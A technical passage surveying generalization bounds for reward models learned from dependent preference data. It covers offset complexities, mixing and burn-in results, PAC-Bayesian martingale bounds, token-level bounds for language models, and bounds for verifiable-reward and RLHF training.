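where $\mathcal G$ contains the differences between each candidate function and the best one. Doubling $g$ doubles the signed sum but quadruples the penalty. If $g$ has the same value $b$ everywhere, for example, the signed average is typically of size $b/\sqrt N$ and the penalty is $cb^2$, so $g$ can contribute only when $b$ is below about $1/(c\sqrt N)$. Distant functions drop out without anyone having to solve for a fixed point.

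For a class of $K$ functions the complexity is of order $\log K/N$, and the proof is short. When the sign $s_j$ arrives, $g(w_j)$ is already a known number. Averaging over the two signs and setting $\lambda=2c$ gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\lambda(s_jg(w_j)-c\,g(w_j)^2)}\,\Big|\,s_1,\dots,s_{j-1}\Big]\le e^{(\lambda^2/2-\lambda c)\,g(w_j)^2}=1.$$

The product of these factors over all turns therefore has mean at most one, much like the likelihood product. The largest of $K$ such products is at most their sum, whose mean is at most $K$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda N$ gives

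$$\mathbb E\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(s_j\,g(w_j)-c\,g(w_j)^2\Big)\le\frac{\log K}{2cN}.$$

With a million functions, 10,000 comparisons and $c=1$, the bound is 0.0007. Without the penalty, it is 0.053 for functions with values between −1 and 1. Liang and colleagues prove the inequality for independent data, but their proof conditions only on earlier signs, so the inequality also holds on a tree.

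Linear functions $g=\eta^\top v$ have an exact formula. Writing $S=\sum_js_jv_j$ and $Q=\sum_jv_jv_j^\top$, the largest value over all weights is

$$\frac1{4cN}\,S^\top Q^{-1}S.$$

If the feature differences are fixed in advance, its mean is $d/(4cN)$, the same $d/N$ rate as in the standard proof. In a conversation, later feature differences can depend on earlier signs, so $Q$ may be correlated with $S$. Adding a small multiple $\lambda I$ of the identity matrix to $Q$ makes this manageable. Each new comparison then raises the expected value of $S^\top Q^{-1}S$ by at most $v_j^\top Q_j^{-1}v_j$, where $Q_j$ includes the comparisons through $j$, because the cross term has mean zero. These increases add up to at most

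$$\log\det\Big(I+\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_jv_j^\top\Big),$$

which takes the place of $d$. In the running example, with uncorrelated features of mean square 1 and $\lambda=1$, it equals $50\log(10{,}001)$, or about 460. Dependence can thus increase the bound by a factor of about nine. A developer can compute the determinant from the recorded comparisons, and the theory of bandits has a standard high-probability version of the bound that uses it. If the recorded responses differed in only five of the 50 features, the logarithm would be 46.

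The penalty does not help in the bisection example, where some threshold fits every label. That threshold's predicted probabilities are always 0.2 away from the correct 0.5. With $c=1$, the signs add 0.2 per label and the penalty subtracts only 0.04, however long the conversation lasts.

### Rates for online regression

Rakhlin and Sridharan apply the sequential version of this complexity to a forecaster who sees a context, makes a prediction and then learns the outcome. The loss is the squared error, and the outcomes can be any sequence of bounded numbers. Apart from constants, they bound the regret per round by

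$$\frac{\log\mathcal N(\gamma)}{N}+\frac1{\sqrt N}\int_0^{\gamma}\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon$$

when $p$ is below 2, where $\mathcal N$ is the sequential covering number and $\gamma$ can be any radius. The first term comes from the finite-class bound for a cover of radius $\gamma$. The second is Dudley's integral for the remaining small corrections. With entropy $\varepsilon^{-p}$, the two terms balance at $\gamma=N^{-1/(2+p)}$, which gives the localized rate $N^{-2/(2+p)}$. Above $p=2$, the curvature of the loss no longer helps and the rate is $N^{-1/p}$.

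The table shows what these rates come to for 10,000 comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Growth of entropy | Sequential complexity without localization | Single cover | Offset complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| $p=1$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| $p=1.5$ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| $p=3$ | 0.046 | 0.1 | 0.046 |

Rakhlin and Sridharan also prove matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors. They conclude that online regression is no harder on arbitrary sequences than on independent data, again up to logarithms, when the sequential entropy of a class is about as large as its entropy for independent data. This holds for smooth functions on a bounded set of inputs but not for thresholds, whose regret never shrinks on a bisection, although independent data would give a rate of about $\log N/N$. Arbitrary outcomes are also harder when $p$ exceeds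 2. For independent data and a correct model, the best estimator still achieves $N^{-2/(2+p)}$, or 0.025 at $p=3$, compared with 0.046 in the table.

Low regret implies accurate forecasts if the label noise is a martingale difference. The forecaster chooses each prediction before the label arrives, so its expected squared loss exceeds that of the true probability by exactly the squared distance between the prediction and that probability. The sum of these squared distances is therefore at most the regret, on average. But the forecaster doesn't provide the single reward function that a developer needs.

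### New conversations and the burn-in

In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) prove a guarantee for one function, the least-squares fit to a time series in which each outcome is $f^*(x_j)+\xi_j$ and the function class contains $f^*$. The noise $\xi_j$ must be a martingale difference, and for explicit rates they also assume that it is sub-Gaussian (very large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution). A preference label equals its Bradley-Terry probability plus bounded noise, so preference labels fit this setting if the developer trains the reward model on the squared error between each label and its predicted probability.

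Let $\mathcal G$ contain the differences between the candidate functions and $f^*$. Since the fitted function has the lowest squared error on the sample, the average of its squared distance from $f^*$ on the recorded contexts is at most

$$M_N=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(4\,\xi_j\,g(x_j)-g(x_j)^2\Big).$$

This is an offset complexity with the real noise in place of random signs, so the proof doesn't need symmetrization. For a million models and 95% confidence, the exponential argument above gives $M_N\le2\times16.8/10{,}000$, and therefore the same bound on the error in the label probabilities as the likelihood argument. For larger classes, chaining with covers in the largest-difference distance gives a rate of $N^{-2/(2+p)}$ when $p$ is below 2, and none of these results requires mixing.

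Dependence matters when Ziemann and Tu generalize from the recorded contexts to a new sequence with the same distribution. A function might be close to $f^*$ on the recorded contexts and far from it elsewhere. They rule this out with a lower isometry, which requires every function outside a small ball around $f^*$ to have an average squared distance from $f^*$ on the sample of at least one eighth of its expected value. The guarantee requires only this lower bound, so it still holds if a function's errors are larger on the sample than expected.

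Lower isometry depends on a moment condition called hypercontractivity, which requires, for some constants $C$ and $1\le\alpha\le2$,

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[g(x_j)^4\big]\le C\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[g(x_j)^2\big]\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

Every bounded class satisfies the condition with $\alpha=1$, but keeping dependence out of the leading term requires a larger $\alpha$. The condition limits how rarely a function can take large values. For example, if a feature equals 1 in one comparison out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise, $\alpha=2$ requires $C$ to be at least 1,000.

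A dependency matrix $\Gamma$ measures how much the past reveals about the future. Its entry for turns $i<j$ is the square root of twice the largest change in the probability of any event from turn $j$ onwards that information up to turn $i$ can cause. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0. If $\alpha=2$ and no function in the class exceeds $B$, the expected squared error on a new sequence is at most

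$$8\,\mathbb E[M_N]+\tau^2+B^2K_\tau\exp\Big(-\frac{N}{8C\|\Gamma\|^2}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the radius of the small ball and $K_\tau$ is the size of a cover of its boundary. The matrix appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially. Once there is enough data to make it negligible, the error falls at the same rate as for independent data. Ziemann and Tu call the required amount of data the burn-in.

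For $n$ independent conversations of $T$ turns, $\|\Gamma\|^2$ is at most $T^2$, or 100 in the running example, however the turns within a conversation depend on each other. Suppose the two responses differ by $+1$ or $-1$ in each of the 50 features, independently across features, though the differences may stay the same throughout a conversation. Then $C=3$ is enough for linear functions, and the logarithm of $K_\tau$ is at most 186. The exponential term becomes small only when $N$ exceeds about $8\times3\times100\times186$, or roughly 450,000 comparisons from 45,000 conversations.

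Most of this burn-in comes from the method of proof. Conversations are independent, so applying the same lower-tail inequality to the average of each one shows that about 4,500 conversations are enough. Random matrix theory gives a much smaller number. With 1,000 conversations whose features never change, the smallest ratio between the sample and population mean squares is near 0.6, well above the required one eighth. By the same calculation, about 120 conversations would be enough, so even 4,500 is far too cautious.

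Other kinds of dependence are more serious. If the influence of the opening prompt never fades in a single conversation, $\|\Gamma\|^2$ is of order $N^2$, so adding turns never completes the burn-in. Retraining can have the same effect because it makes separate conversations dependent. For classes with polynomial entropy, Ziemann and Tu require $\|\Gamma\|^2$ to grow more slowly than $N^{1-p/(2+p)}$, which is $N^{2/3}$ when $p=1$.

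### Users with different tastes

The noise condition fails if users have fixed tastes that the reward function ignores. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound by Nagaraj and colleagues for linear regression with an incorrect model, which implies that dependence can permanently reduce the effective sample size in the worst case. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) shows when the reduction is smaller. It drops the martingale condition, and it allows an incorrect model if the class is convex, as it is for linear rewards with bounded weights, but it requires a stationary β-mixing sequence.

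Their method applies Bernstein's inequality to blocks. For blocks of $k$ observations that are independent of one another, the average of $N$ centred terms of size at most $a$ exceeds zero by no more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{v\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{4ak\log(1/\delta)}{3N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $v$ is the variance of a block's sum divided by $k$. Take the fraction of concise choices among 10,000 labels, in blocks of ten. If the labels are actually independent fair coins, the margin is 0.019 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.0175 without blocks. Hoeffding's inequality would go from 0.012 to 0.039. With the two kinds of user from the earlier example, the variance of a block is 4.24 times as large and Bernstein's margin is 0.038. The method therefore charges for the correlation that exists, without assuming that all ten labels are copies.

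Extending this to a class of functions is difficult because the last term contains the block length $k$. For functions near the best one, the variance is small, and the last term can become just as large. Ziemann and colleagues avoid this by requiring a function's high moments to shrink along with its mean square. They verify the requirement for finite classes, bounded smooth functions and linear regression with sub-Gaussian features, among others. Mixing then affects only terms that shrink faster than the leading one, which for a model with $d$ parameters is

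$$\text{(weak variance)}\times\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The weak variance is the largest value of $v$ over all directions in which the fitted function could differ from the best one, after scaling each direction to have mean square 1.

This nearly justifies using the design effect for a trained model. In the example with two kinds of user, the leading term matches the earlier figure of 0.021, which came from dividing 50 by the effective sample size. This term can still be pessimistic, because the theorem applies the largest design effect to every feature, even if tastes affect only the weight on length. Separate conversations make natural blocks, but the stationarity requirement fails within a conversation.

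### What changes for the logistic loss

Developers normally train reward models on the logistic loss, whereas Ziemann and Tu's theorem and its sequel concern squared error. Much of the argument carries over. Let $u_j$ be the true difference in reward between the two responses in comparison $j$, and let $u_j+h_j$ be the difference under another reward function. If both lie between $-b$ and $b$, the curvature of the loss is at least $\kappa$, as in the standard proof, so switching from the true reward to the other function changes the loss by at least

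$$-\xi_jh_j+\frac\kappa2h_j^2.$$

The maximum-likelihood choice has an average loss no higher than the truth's. Writing $\hat h_j$ for its errors and rearranging gives

$$\frac\kappa4\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat h_j^2\;\le\;\sup_h\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\xi_jh_j-\frac\kappa4h_j^2\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an offset complexity with $c=\kappa/4$, so the exponential argument and the chaining bound apply as before. For smooth rewards, this improves the rate on the recorded contexts from $N^{-1/(1+p)}$ to $N^{-2/(2+p)}$. Lower isometry depends only on the functions $h$ and the contexts, so the choice of loss doesn't affect the burn-in.

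The curvature is more costly than in the likelihood argument. For $K$ functions, the inequality gives a mean squared error in the reward difference of at most

$$\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{\kappa^2N}.$$

With a million models in the running example, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.55, compared with 0.36 from the likelihood product, where $\kappa$ appeared only to the first power. The additional factor of $1/\kappa$ comes from treating every label as if its noise had the variance of a fair coin. At the true reward, the curvature and the noise variance both equal $\sigma(u_j)\sigma(-u_j)$, so both are small when one response is much better than the other. Using this conditional variance in the argument, as Freedman's inequality does, replaces $1/\kappa^2$ with a factor of order $b^2/\kappa$. For large $b$ this grows roughly like $e^b$ instead of $e^{2b}$.

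A similar effect appears in online prediction. *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions* (2015) extends the rates for squared error to other losses. For losses like the logistic one, its bound depends on the curvature $\kappa$ through the factor $\kappa^{-(2-p)/(2+p)}$. At $p=1$, raising the maximum reward difference from 2 to 10 multiplies the bound by 13, until the slower rate of about $N^{-1/2}$ applies.

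Jia's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Statistical Learning* (2026), presents sequential square-root entropy, a complexity measure designed for the logarithmic loss. Unlike squared error, the logarithmic loss can be arbitrarily large when a forecaster makes a confident mistake, so the usual bounds on random-sign sums fail. Jia develops techniques for sums with unbounded terms and covers the square roots of the predicted probabilities rather than the probabilities. The Hellinger distance in the likelihood argument is also based on the distance between square roots. The idea dates from *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025), which has the same title as a chapter of the thesis.

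For Bradley-Terry models, the slope of $\sqrt{\sigma(u)}$ is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\sigma(u)}\,\sigma(-u)$, which is never more than 0.193. A cover that approximates every reward difference within $\varepsilon$ therefore approximates the square roots of the label probabilities within $0.193\,\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the curvature $\kappa$, and it is the same whether rewards differ by at most 2 or at most 10.

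Jia proves upper and lower bounds on the regret for binary labels with contexts, the form that preference labels take. The thesis also derives lower bounds on the offset complexity of any bounded class. These results also concern forecasters rather than a single fitted reward function. Another part of the thesis covers reinforcement learning from preferences, where Jia extends results about feedback on whole trajectories.

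### Localization with retrained models

Haußmann and colleagues apply a local argument to data that earlier versions of a model helped collect. They study fitted Q-iteration, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of actions by repeated regression. In each round, the algorithm collects a new batch of data, often by following its current estimate with some random exploration. It then regresses the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state on the current state and action. Given the history, the current estimate is fixed, so each round is a regression with martingale noise.

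Their first theorem uses sequential symmetrization without localization. It bounds the squared error of a round by a global complexity, which is at least of order $n^{-1/2}$ for a batch of size $n$ if some loss in the class is nonzero. The resulting bound on the root-mean-square error therefore cannot fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

Their second theorem compares the noise of each function with that function's own squared distance from the target, as an offset complexity does, and takes a union bound over a cover. If the class contains the target and the algorithm minimizes the loss exactly, the root-mean-square error in each of $K$ rounds is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

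$$10A\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N_\infty(B/n)+\log(6K/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $B$ bounds the functions, $A$ bounds the error and $\mathcal N_\infty$ is the covering number in the largest-difference distance. For linear functions and networks of fixed size, the error falls at $n^{-1/2}$ apart from logarithms. Haußmann and colleagues disclose that Claude proposed and proved this theorem, and that they verified it.

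The faster rate gives a tighter bound only for very large samples. For one round with 50 linear features, 95% confidence, and weights and features of length at most 1, a batch of 10,000 observations gives an error bound of $0.35A$ from the first theorem and $2.2A$ from the second, which is more than the largest possible error. The second bound becomes informative at about 59,000 observations and tighter than the first only at about 57 million. Its covering number grows exponentially with the number of features, while the first bound has no factor for that number.

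When the entropy grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$, their single cover gives a squared error of order $n^{-1/(1+p)}$, which is smaller than $n^{-1/2}$ only when $p < 1$. They suggest offset sequential complexities as a natural way to improve this rate, but leave that for future work.

Preference learning avoids one restriction in their analysis of fitted Q-iteration, which can use each observation in only one round. The regression target in fitted Q-iteration changes with the current estimate, so reusing old data would make the target depend on the noise in that data. A rater's true reward doesn't change when the developer retrains the model, so the developer can pool all the comparisons collected so far, as in the likelihood argument.

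## PAC-Bayesian bounds for dependent turns

Unlike the likelihood argument, a PAC-Bayesian bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") does not need a model class that contains the true label probabilities or, for an infinite class, a cover that is accurate at every context. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over models, called the prior $P$. After training, the developer reports another, the posterior $Q$, which does not have to come from Bayes' rule. The bound limits the average loss of models drawn from $Q$, and it grows with the distance between $Q$ and $P$.

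### From a single model to a distribution over models

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The error rate is an example: a comparison counts as 1 if the reward function scores the rejected response higher and as 0 otherwise. For a fixed reward function $r$, let $D_j(r)=\mathbb E[\ell_j(r)\mid H_j]-\ell_j(r)$ be the amount by which the expected loss on comparison $j$ exceeds the actual loss. Given the history, $D_j(r)$ has mean zero and a range of at most 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the mean of $e^{\lambda D_j(r)}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any $\lambda>0$. As with the likelihood ratios, multiplying these factors from turn to turn gives a product whose mean never rises above one:

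$$M_N(r)=\prod_{j=1}^{N}e^{\lambda D_j(r)-\lambda^2/8},\qquad\mathbb E\,M_N(r)\le1.$$

The average of $M_N(r)$ over the prior also has mean at most one, because the prior does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, this average is at most $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. What remains is to get from the prior to the posterior. Jensen's inequality gives, for every $Q$ at once,

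$$\mathbb E_{r\sim Q}\big[\log M_N(r)\big]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb E_{r\sim P}\big[M_N(r)\big],\qquad\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{r\sim Q}\Big[\log\frac{Q(r)}{P(r)}\Big].$$

This step is called a change of measure, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is its price. Because the inequality holds for every $Q$, training may choose $Q$ after seeing all the labels. Writing out $\log M_N(r)$ and dividing by $\lambda N$, we get

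$$\mathbb E_Q\big[\bar L_N(r)\big]\le\mathbb E_Q\big[\hat L_N(r)\big]+\frac\lambda8+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda N}.$$

With a divergence of 500 and 95% confidence, the best $\lambda$ for 10,000 comparisons is 0.63, and the conditional risk exceeds the average loss by at most 0.16. Treating the 1,000 conversations as the observations raises this bound to 0.50, which is useless for an error rate because guessing already achieves 0.50. However, only the 0.50 bound applies to new conversations.

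The derivation does not require a correct model, so the bound also holds when raters tire, users have different tastes, or the developer retrains the model during collection. However, its rate is $1/\sqrt N$, slower than the $1/N$ rate from the likelihood argument.

### What a divergence of 500 buys

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model $r$ from a discrete list, the divergence is $\log(1/P(r))$. With a million equally likely models, the divergence is 13.8 and the margin is 0.029. If the prior gives shorter descriptions higher probability, the divergence is roughly the length of the model's description in bits times $\log 2$. A divergence of 500 then corresponds to about 720 bits, enough for 50 weights of 14 bits each.

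We can also fix the margin at 0.1 and solve for the description length. The description can be about 280 bits long with 10,000 turns, but only about 25 bits with 1,000 conversations, or half a bit per feature.

A continuous prior can give a smaller margin than writing out the weights. In the running example, suppose the weights and feature vectors have length at most 1, the prior is normal with variance 1/50 for each weight, and the posterior is centred on the fitted weights with a standard deviation of 0.05. The random part of the weights then shifts a reward difference by at most about 0.1. The posterior's divergence from the prior is at most 55, which gives a margin of 0.054, compared with 0.16 on the same scale for the single cover in the standard proof.

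The bisection example shows how the divergence term responds to a real failure. Let the prior be uniform over ideal lengths between 0 and 1. After $N$ turns of one long conversation, the thresholds that fit every label occupy an interval of length $2^{-N}$. A posterior on that interval has a divergence of $N\log2$ from the prior, and the margin settles at 0.59 however long the conversation lasts. The true gap is 0.5, because the thresholds make no errors on the recorded labels but are wrong about half of all new coin tosses. With 1,000 separate conversations of ten turns, the posterior can spread over one of the $2^{10}$ cells, so the divergence is only 6.9 and the margin is 0.022.

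### Sharper versions of the exponential

The derivation fixed $\lambda$ in advance, but the best value depends on the divergence, which the developer learns only after training. The developer can instead fix a small grid of values in advance and choose among them after training. A grid of ten values, doubling from 1/64 to 8, adds $\log 10$ to the bound's complexity term, and one of the values is always close enough to the best for a sample of this size. In the example, the margin rises from 0.159 to at most 0.169. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) use a similar grid to prove their bounds in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*.

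Hoeffding's lemma does not use the variance of the loss, but Seldin and colleagues also prove a Bernstein version that does. For losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed $\lambda\le1$, it replaces $\lambda/8$ with $(e-2)\lambda\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average variance given the history. This gives a tighter bound only if $\bar v$ is below about 0.17, which corresponds to an error rate of about 22% if every comparison is equally hard. Anthropic's preference model was wrong on 26% of held-out comparisons even in the easiest phase, so the Bernstein version may offer little improvement when human labels are noisy.

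Their third version is the tightest when there are few errors. Write

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

for the divergence between two coins that land heads with probability $p$ and $q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the divergence between the average loss and its expected value is at most $\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log((N+1)/\delta)\big)/N$. The table shows the resulting limits on the conditional error rate for a divergence of 500 and 10,000 comparisons, leaving out the cost of the grid. The Bernstein column assumes the largest variance that the error rate permits.

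| Error rate on the recorded labels | Hoeffding | Bernstein | kl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| 26% | 42% | 45% | 41% |

The kl theorem assumes that a model's expected loss is the same at every step whatever happened before. Conversations violate this, because some turns are harder to judge than others. However, a fixed $\lambda$ removes the assumption. Let $b_j$ be the expected loss on comparison $j$ given the history. Since $e^{-\lambda\ell}$ is a convex function of the loss, its expected value is at most $1-(1-e^{-\lambda})b_j$. Dividing by this limit at each turn gives a product with mean at most one. The change of measure and a second use of convexity then lead to

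$$\mathbb E_Q\big[\bar L_N(r)\big]\le\frac{1-\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\,\mathbb E_Q\big[\hat L_N(r)\big]-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}\Big)}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

Olivier Catoni's bound for independent data has the same form. With the best $\lambda$ for each row, it reproduces the kl column of the table.

The average of $M_N(r)$ over the prior is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never more than its present one. The bound therefore holds for every $N$ simultaneously by Ville's inequality, as in the likelihood argument. However, a single $\lambda$ suits only one sample size. The value that is best for 10,000 comparisons gives a margin of 0.87 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.087 after 100,000, while the best possible margin after 100,000 is 0.050. The grid fixes this too if it covers the range of sample sizes.

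Haddouche and Guedj use the same kind of supermartingale for losses with heavy tails. Boundedness is unnecessary because, for every real number $u$,

$$e^{u-u^2/6}\le1+u+\frac{u^2}3.$$

Setting $u=\lambda D_j(r)$ and taking expected values, we can replace the $\lambda^2/8$ correction with $\lambda^2D_j(r)^2/6$ plus $\lambda^2/3$ times the conditional variance. The loss then needs only a finite variance, but the developer must assume an upper bound on it. This matters for reward models with unbounded rewards, whose logistic loss can be very large when they are confidently wrong.

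Chromatic PAC-Bayesian bounds, which use dependency graphs, again give 1,000 units and a margin of 0.50. Online-to-PAC conversions instead compare $Q$ with an imaginary forecaster that chooses a distribution over models before each comparison. The forecaster's deviations form a martingale, and the gap for $Q$ exceeds them by at most the forecaster's regret. Standard bounds on that regret contain the same KL divergence. In the version for mixing data, the forecaster receives each outcome only after a delay long enough for the dependence to fade, and a ten-turn conversation is too short for such a delay.

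### Tokens as observations

The largest-scale tests of martingale bounds have been on pretraining, where a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Tokens in a document depend on one another, as turns do in a conversation. Earlier work counted each document as one observation, which left so few observations that the bounds were informative only for models compressed until they wrote ungrammatical text.

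*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens as data points instead. It combines Azuma's inequality with a prior that favours models with short descriptions. If a model's file compresses to $C$ bits, its complexity term in the bound is at most $C\log2+2\log C$. The paper keeps the loss bounded by mixing each prediction with a small share of random guessing.

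LLaMA2-7B, compressed to two bits per parameter, has a bound of 4.28 bits per token on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The bound on its next-token error rate is 47.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version has worse bounds, at 6.39 bits per token and 58.3%. Larger models fit the data better, but their longer descriptions raise the bound by more than the better fit lowers it.

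Lotfi and colleagues computed the bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from the last few, to check that it reflects more than simple word statistics. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, worse than the 7.6 bits for GPT-2, a small early language model, on the same dataset. Chains that used more previous tokens did worse because they store far more statistics.

These results depend on having far more tokens than parameters. At two bits each, 7 billion parameters take 14 billion bits, or about one bit for every 86 tokens. If a reward model of that size had to learn all its weights from 10,000 comparisons, the same calculation would give a margin of about 700, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

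The bound also doesn't cover the loss on new text, only the expected loss if each next token were drawn again after the same context. Lotfi and colleagues state that it does not extend to different contexts, but argue that the quantity is still informative because many continuations are possible at most points in a text. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to generate the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. A correlation across a few sizes of one model is weak evidence that the quantity is informative, because almost any measure of quality improves with size.

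Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bring the variance into token-level bounds. The variance in Freedman's inequality depends on the unknown distribution of text. They replace each token's expected loss with a stand-in that is known before the token appears: the loss that the model itself expects under its own predictions. If $C$ is the price divided by the number of tokens, the gap for losses that never exceed the stand-in by more than $\Delta$ is at most

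$$\Delta C+\Sigma\sqrt C,$$

where $\Sigma$ is at most twice the root-mean-square difference between the actual losses and the stand-in. If predictions become more reliable with scale, the second term shrinks.

Finzi and colleagues apply the bound to Pythia, a family of open models, at checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter. In their rough illustration, with three bits per parameter, the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). For comparison, the training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing gives a loss of about 11. The variance term fell as the models grew. The largest terms, which come from the model's description length and from limiting the worst-case loss, did not fall at a fixed number of bits per parameter.

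A model's information content can also be estimated from its training curve, on the principle that the drop in loss limits how much information the model can have absorbed. This estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the bound's complexity penalty per token falls with scale. For models the size of Pythia, however, it gives weaker bounds than counting the bits in the weights.

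The published experiments concern next-token prediction, but a preference label is in effect a token from a vocabulary of two. It is even easier to handle. Once both candidates are on the screen, the logistic loss of a reward function $r$ can take only two values, and they differ by exactly the size of the reward difference $\Delta_j(r)$ that the function predicts. We can therefore use this difference as the range in Hoeffding's lemma, which changes the bound's second term from $\lambda/8$ to

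$$\frac\lambda8\,\mathbb E_Q\Big[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta_j(r)^2\Big].$$

A developer can compute this term from the recorded comparisons, and it requires no limit on the rewards. If the predicted differences have a root mean square of 1 and the divergence is 500, the margin is 0.16. Using a fixed range of 2 instead of the root mean square would double the margin. As with tokens, the guarantee covers only new labels for the text and candidates already recorded.

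### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a response is correct, for example by running unit tests on code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a lower bound on a trained model's expected accuracy on new prompts. The method treats a whole attempt at a task as one observation, however many turns the attempt takes, and assumes that the prompts are independent.

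The difficulty is that each candidate model produces its own responses, so the sample seems to change with the model. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model. At each step they draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the model's score for that token, and output the token with the highest total. With numbers from a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. A response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. Let $m$ be the number of prompts, $k$ the number of responses to each, and $C$ the model's description length in bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected accuracy is at least the average accuracy minus

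$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\log2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the factor in front, which never falls below 1. Collecting more turns from the same conversations has a similar effect under the conversation-level proof.

Two training steps keep $C$ small. The first trains a large adaptation of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, without restricting the adaptation's size. The second trains a much smaller adaptation to imitate the large one. Each small adaptation has 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values, and takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to describe. The pretrained model adds no bits because the developer had it before seeing the prompts. The small adaptations kept 84% to 97% of the large ones' accuracy.

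The four datasets cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and range in size from about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 percentage points above the measured accuracy of the original model and 6 to 11 points below that of the small adaptation. Zhu and colleagues describe these as the first informative bounds for this kind of training at the billion-parameter scale.

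Preference datasets are much smaller. With the shortest description, 3,426 bits, the martingale bound would give a margin of 0.35 for 10,000 turns. For 1,000 conversations, the margin would be 1.09, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

The database task has several turns because the model can query the database up to five times before it answers. The theorem still applies unchanged when the environment always responds the same way to the same action. When the environment is random, Zhu and colleagues write its responses as a function of the history and additional random numbers that do not depend on the model. They exclude environments that change over time.

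A human user fits this description in principle, since a reply drawn from a fixed distribution can always be written as such a function. The average accuracy, however, would be hard to measure. Zhu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 4,096 prompts, or about 262,000 attempts per dataset. For a dialogue model, each attempt would require a person to hold a new conversation with the trained model and then judge it.

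### Bounds for reward models and RLHF that assume independence

Two PAC-Bayesian bounds from 2026 address preference learning directly, and both assume independent data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the objective a developer measures for a trained policy and the one the developer cares about. One part of the bound covers the change in policy since the preference data were collected. Another covers clipping, which caps the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. Clipping limits noise but changes the objective, so this part does not shrink with more data.

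The remaining part covers sampling. For $n$ independent prompts with $k$ responses each, it is

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(8/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\tau$ is the cap and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on distance from the reference policy. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses each, a divergence of 500, $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=5$, this comes to 1.3, although the reward ranges only from 0 to 1. As in the previous bound, extra responses shrink only the factor that contains $k$. If all responses cost the same, Tang and colleagues find that one response per prompt is the best use of a budget.

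Their bound is more useful for choosing among finished models. If the developer fixes 20 checkpoints before drawing the evaluation prompts, the divergence is at most $\log20$, or 3.0, and the sampling term falls to 0.17. The martingale version works the same way. Choosing the best of 20 finished reward models on 10,000 new comparisons requires a margin of only 0.017, even if the comparisons come from 1,000 conversations.

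In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a reward model that first infers how much each objective, such as safety, matters for a given prompt. The model represents these weights and some features of the responses as random quantities. The authors bound the error rate on new comparisons using a KL divergence for these quantities, and argue that the bound is tighter than the one for an ordinary reward model.

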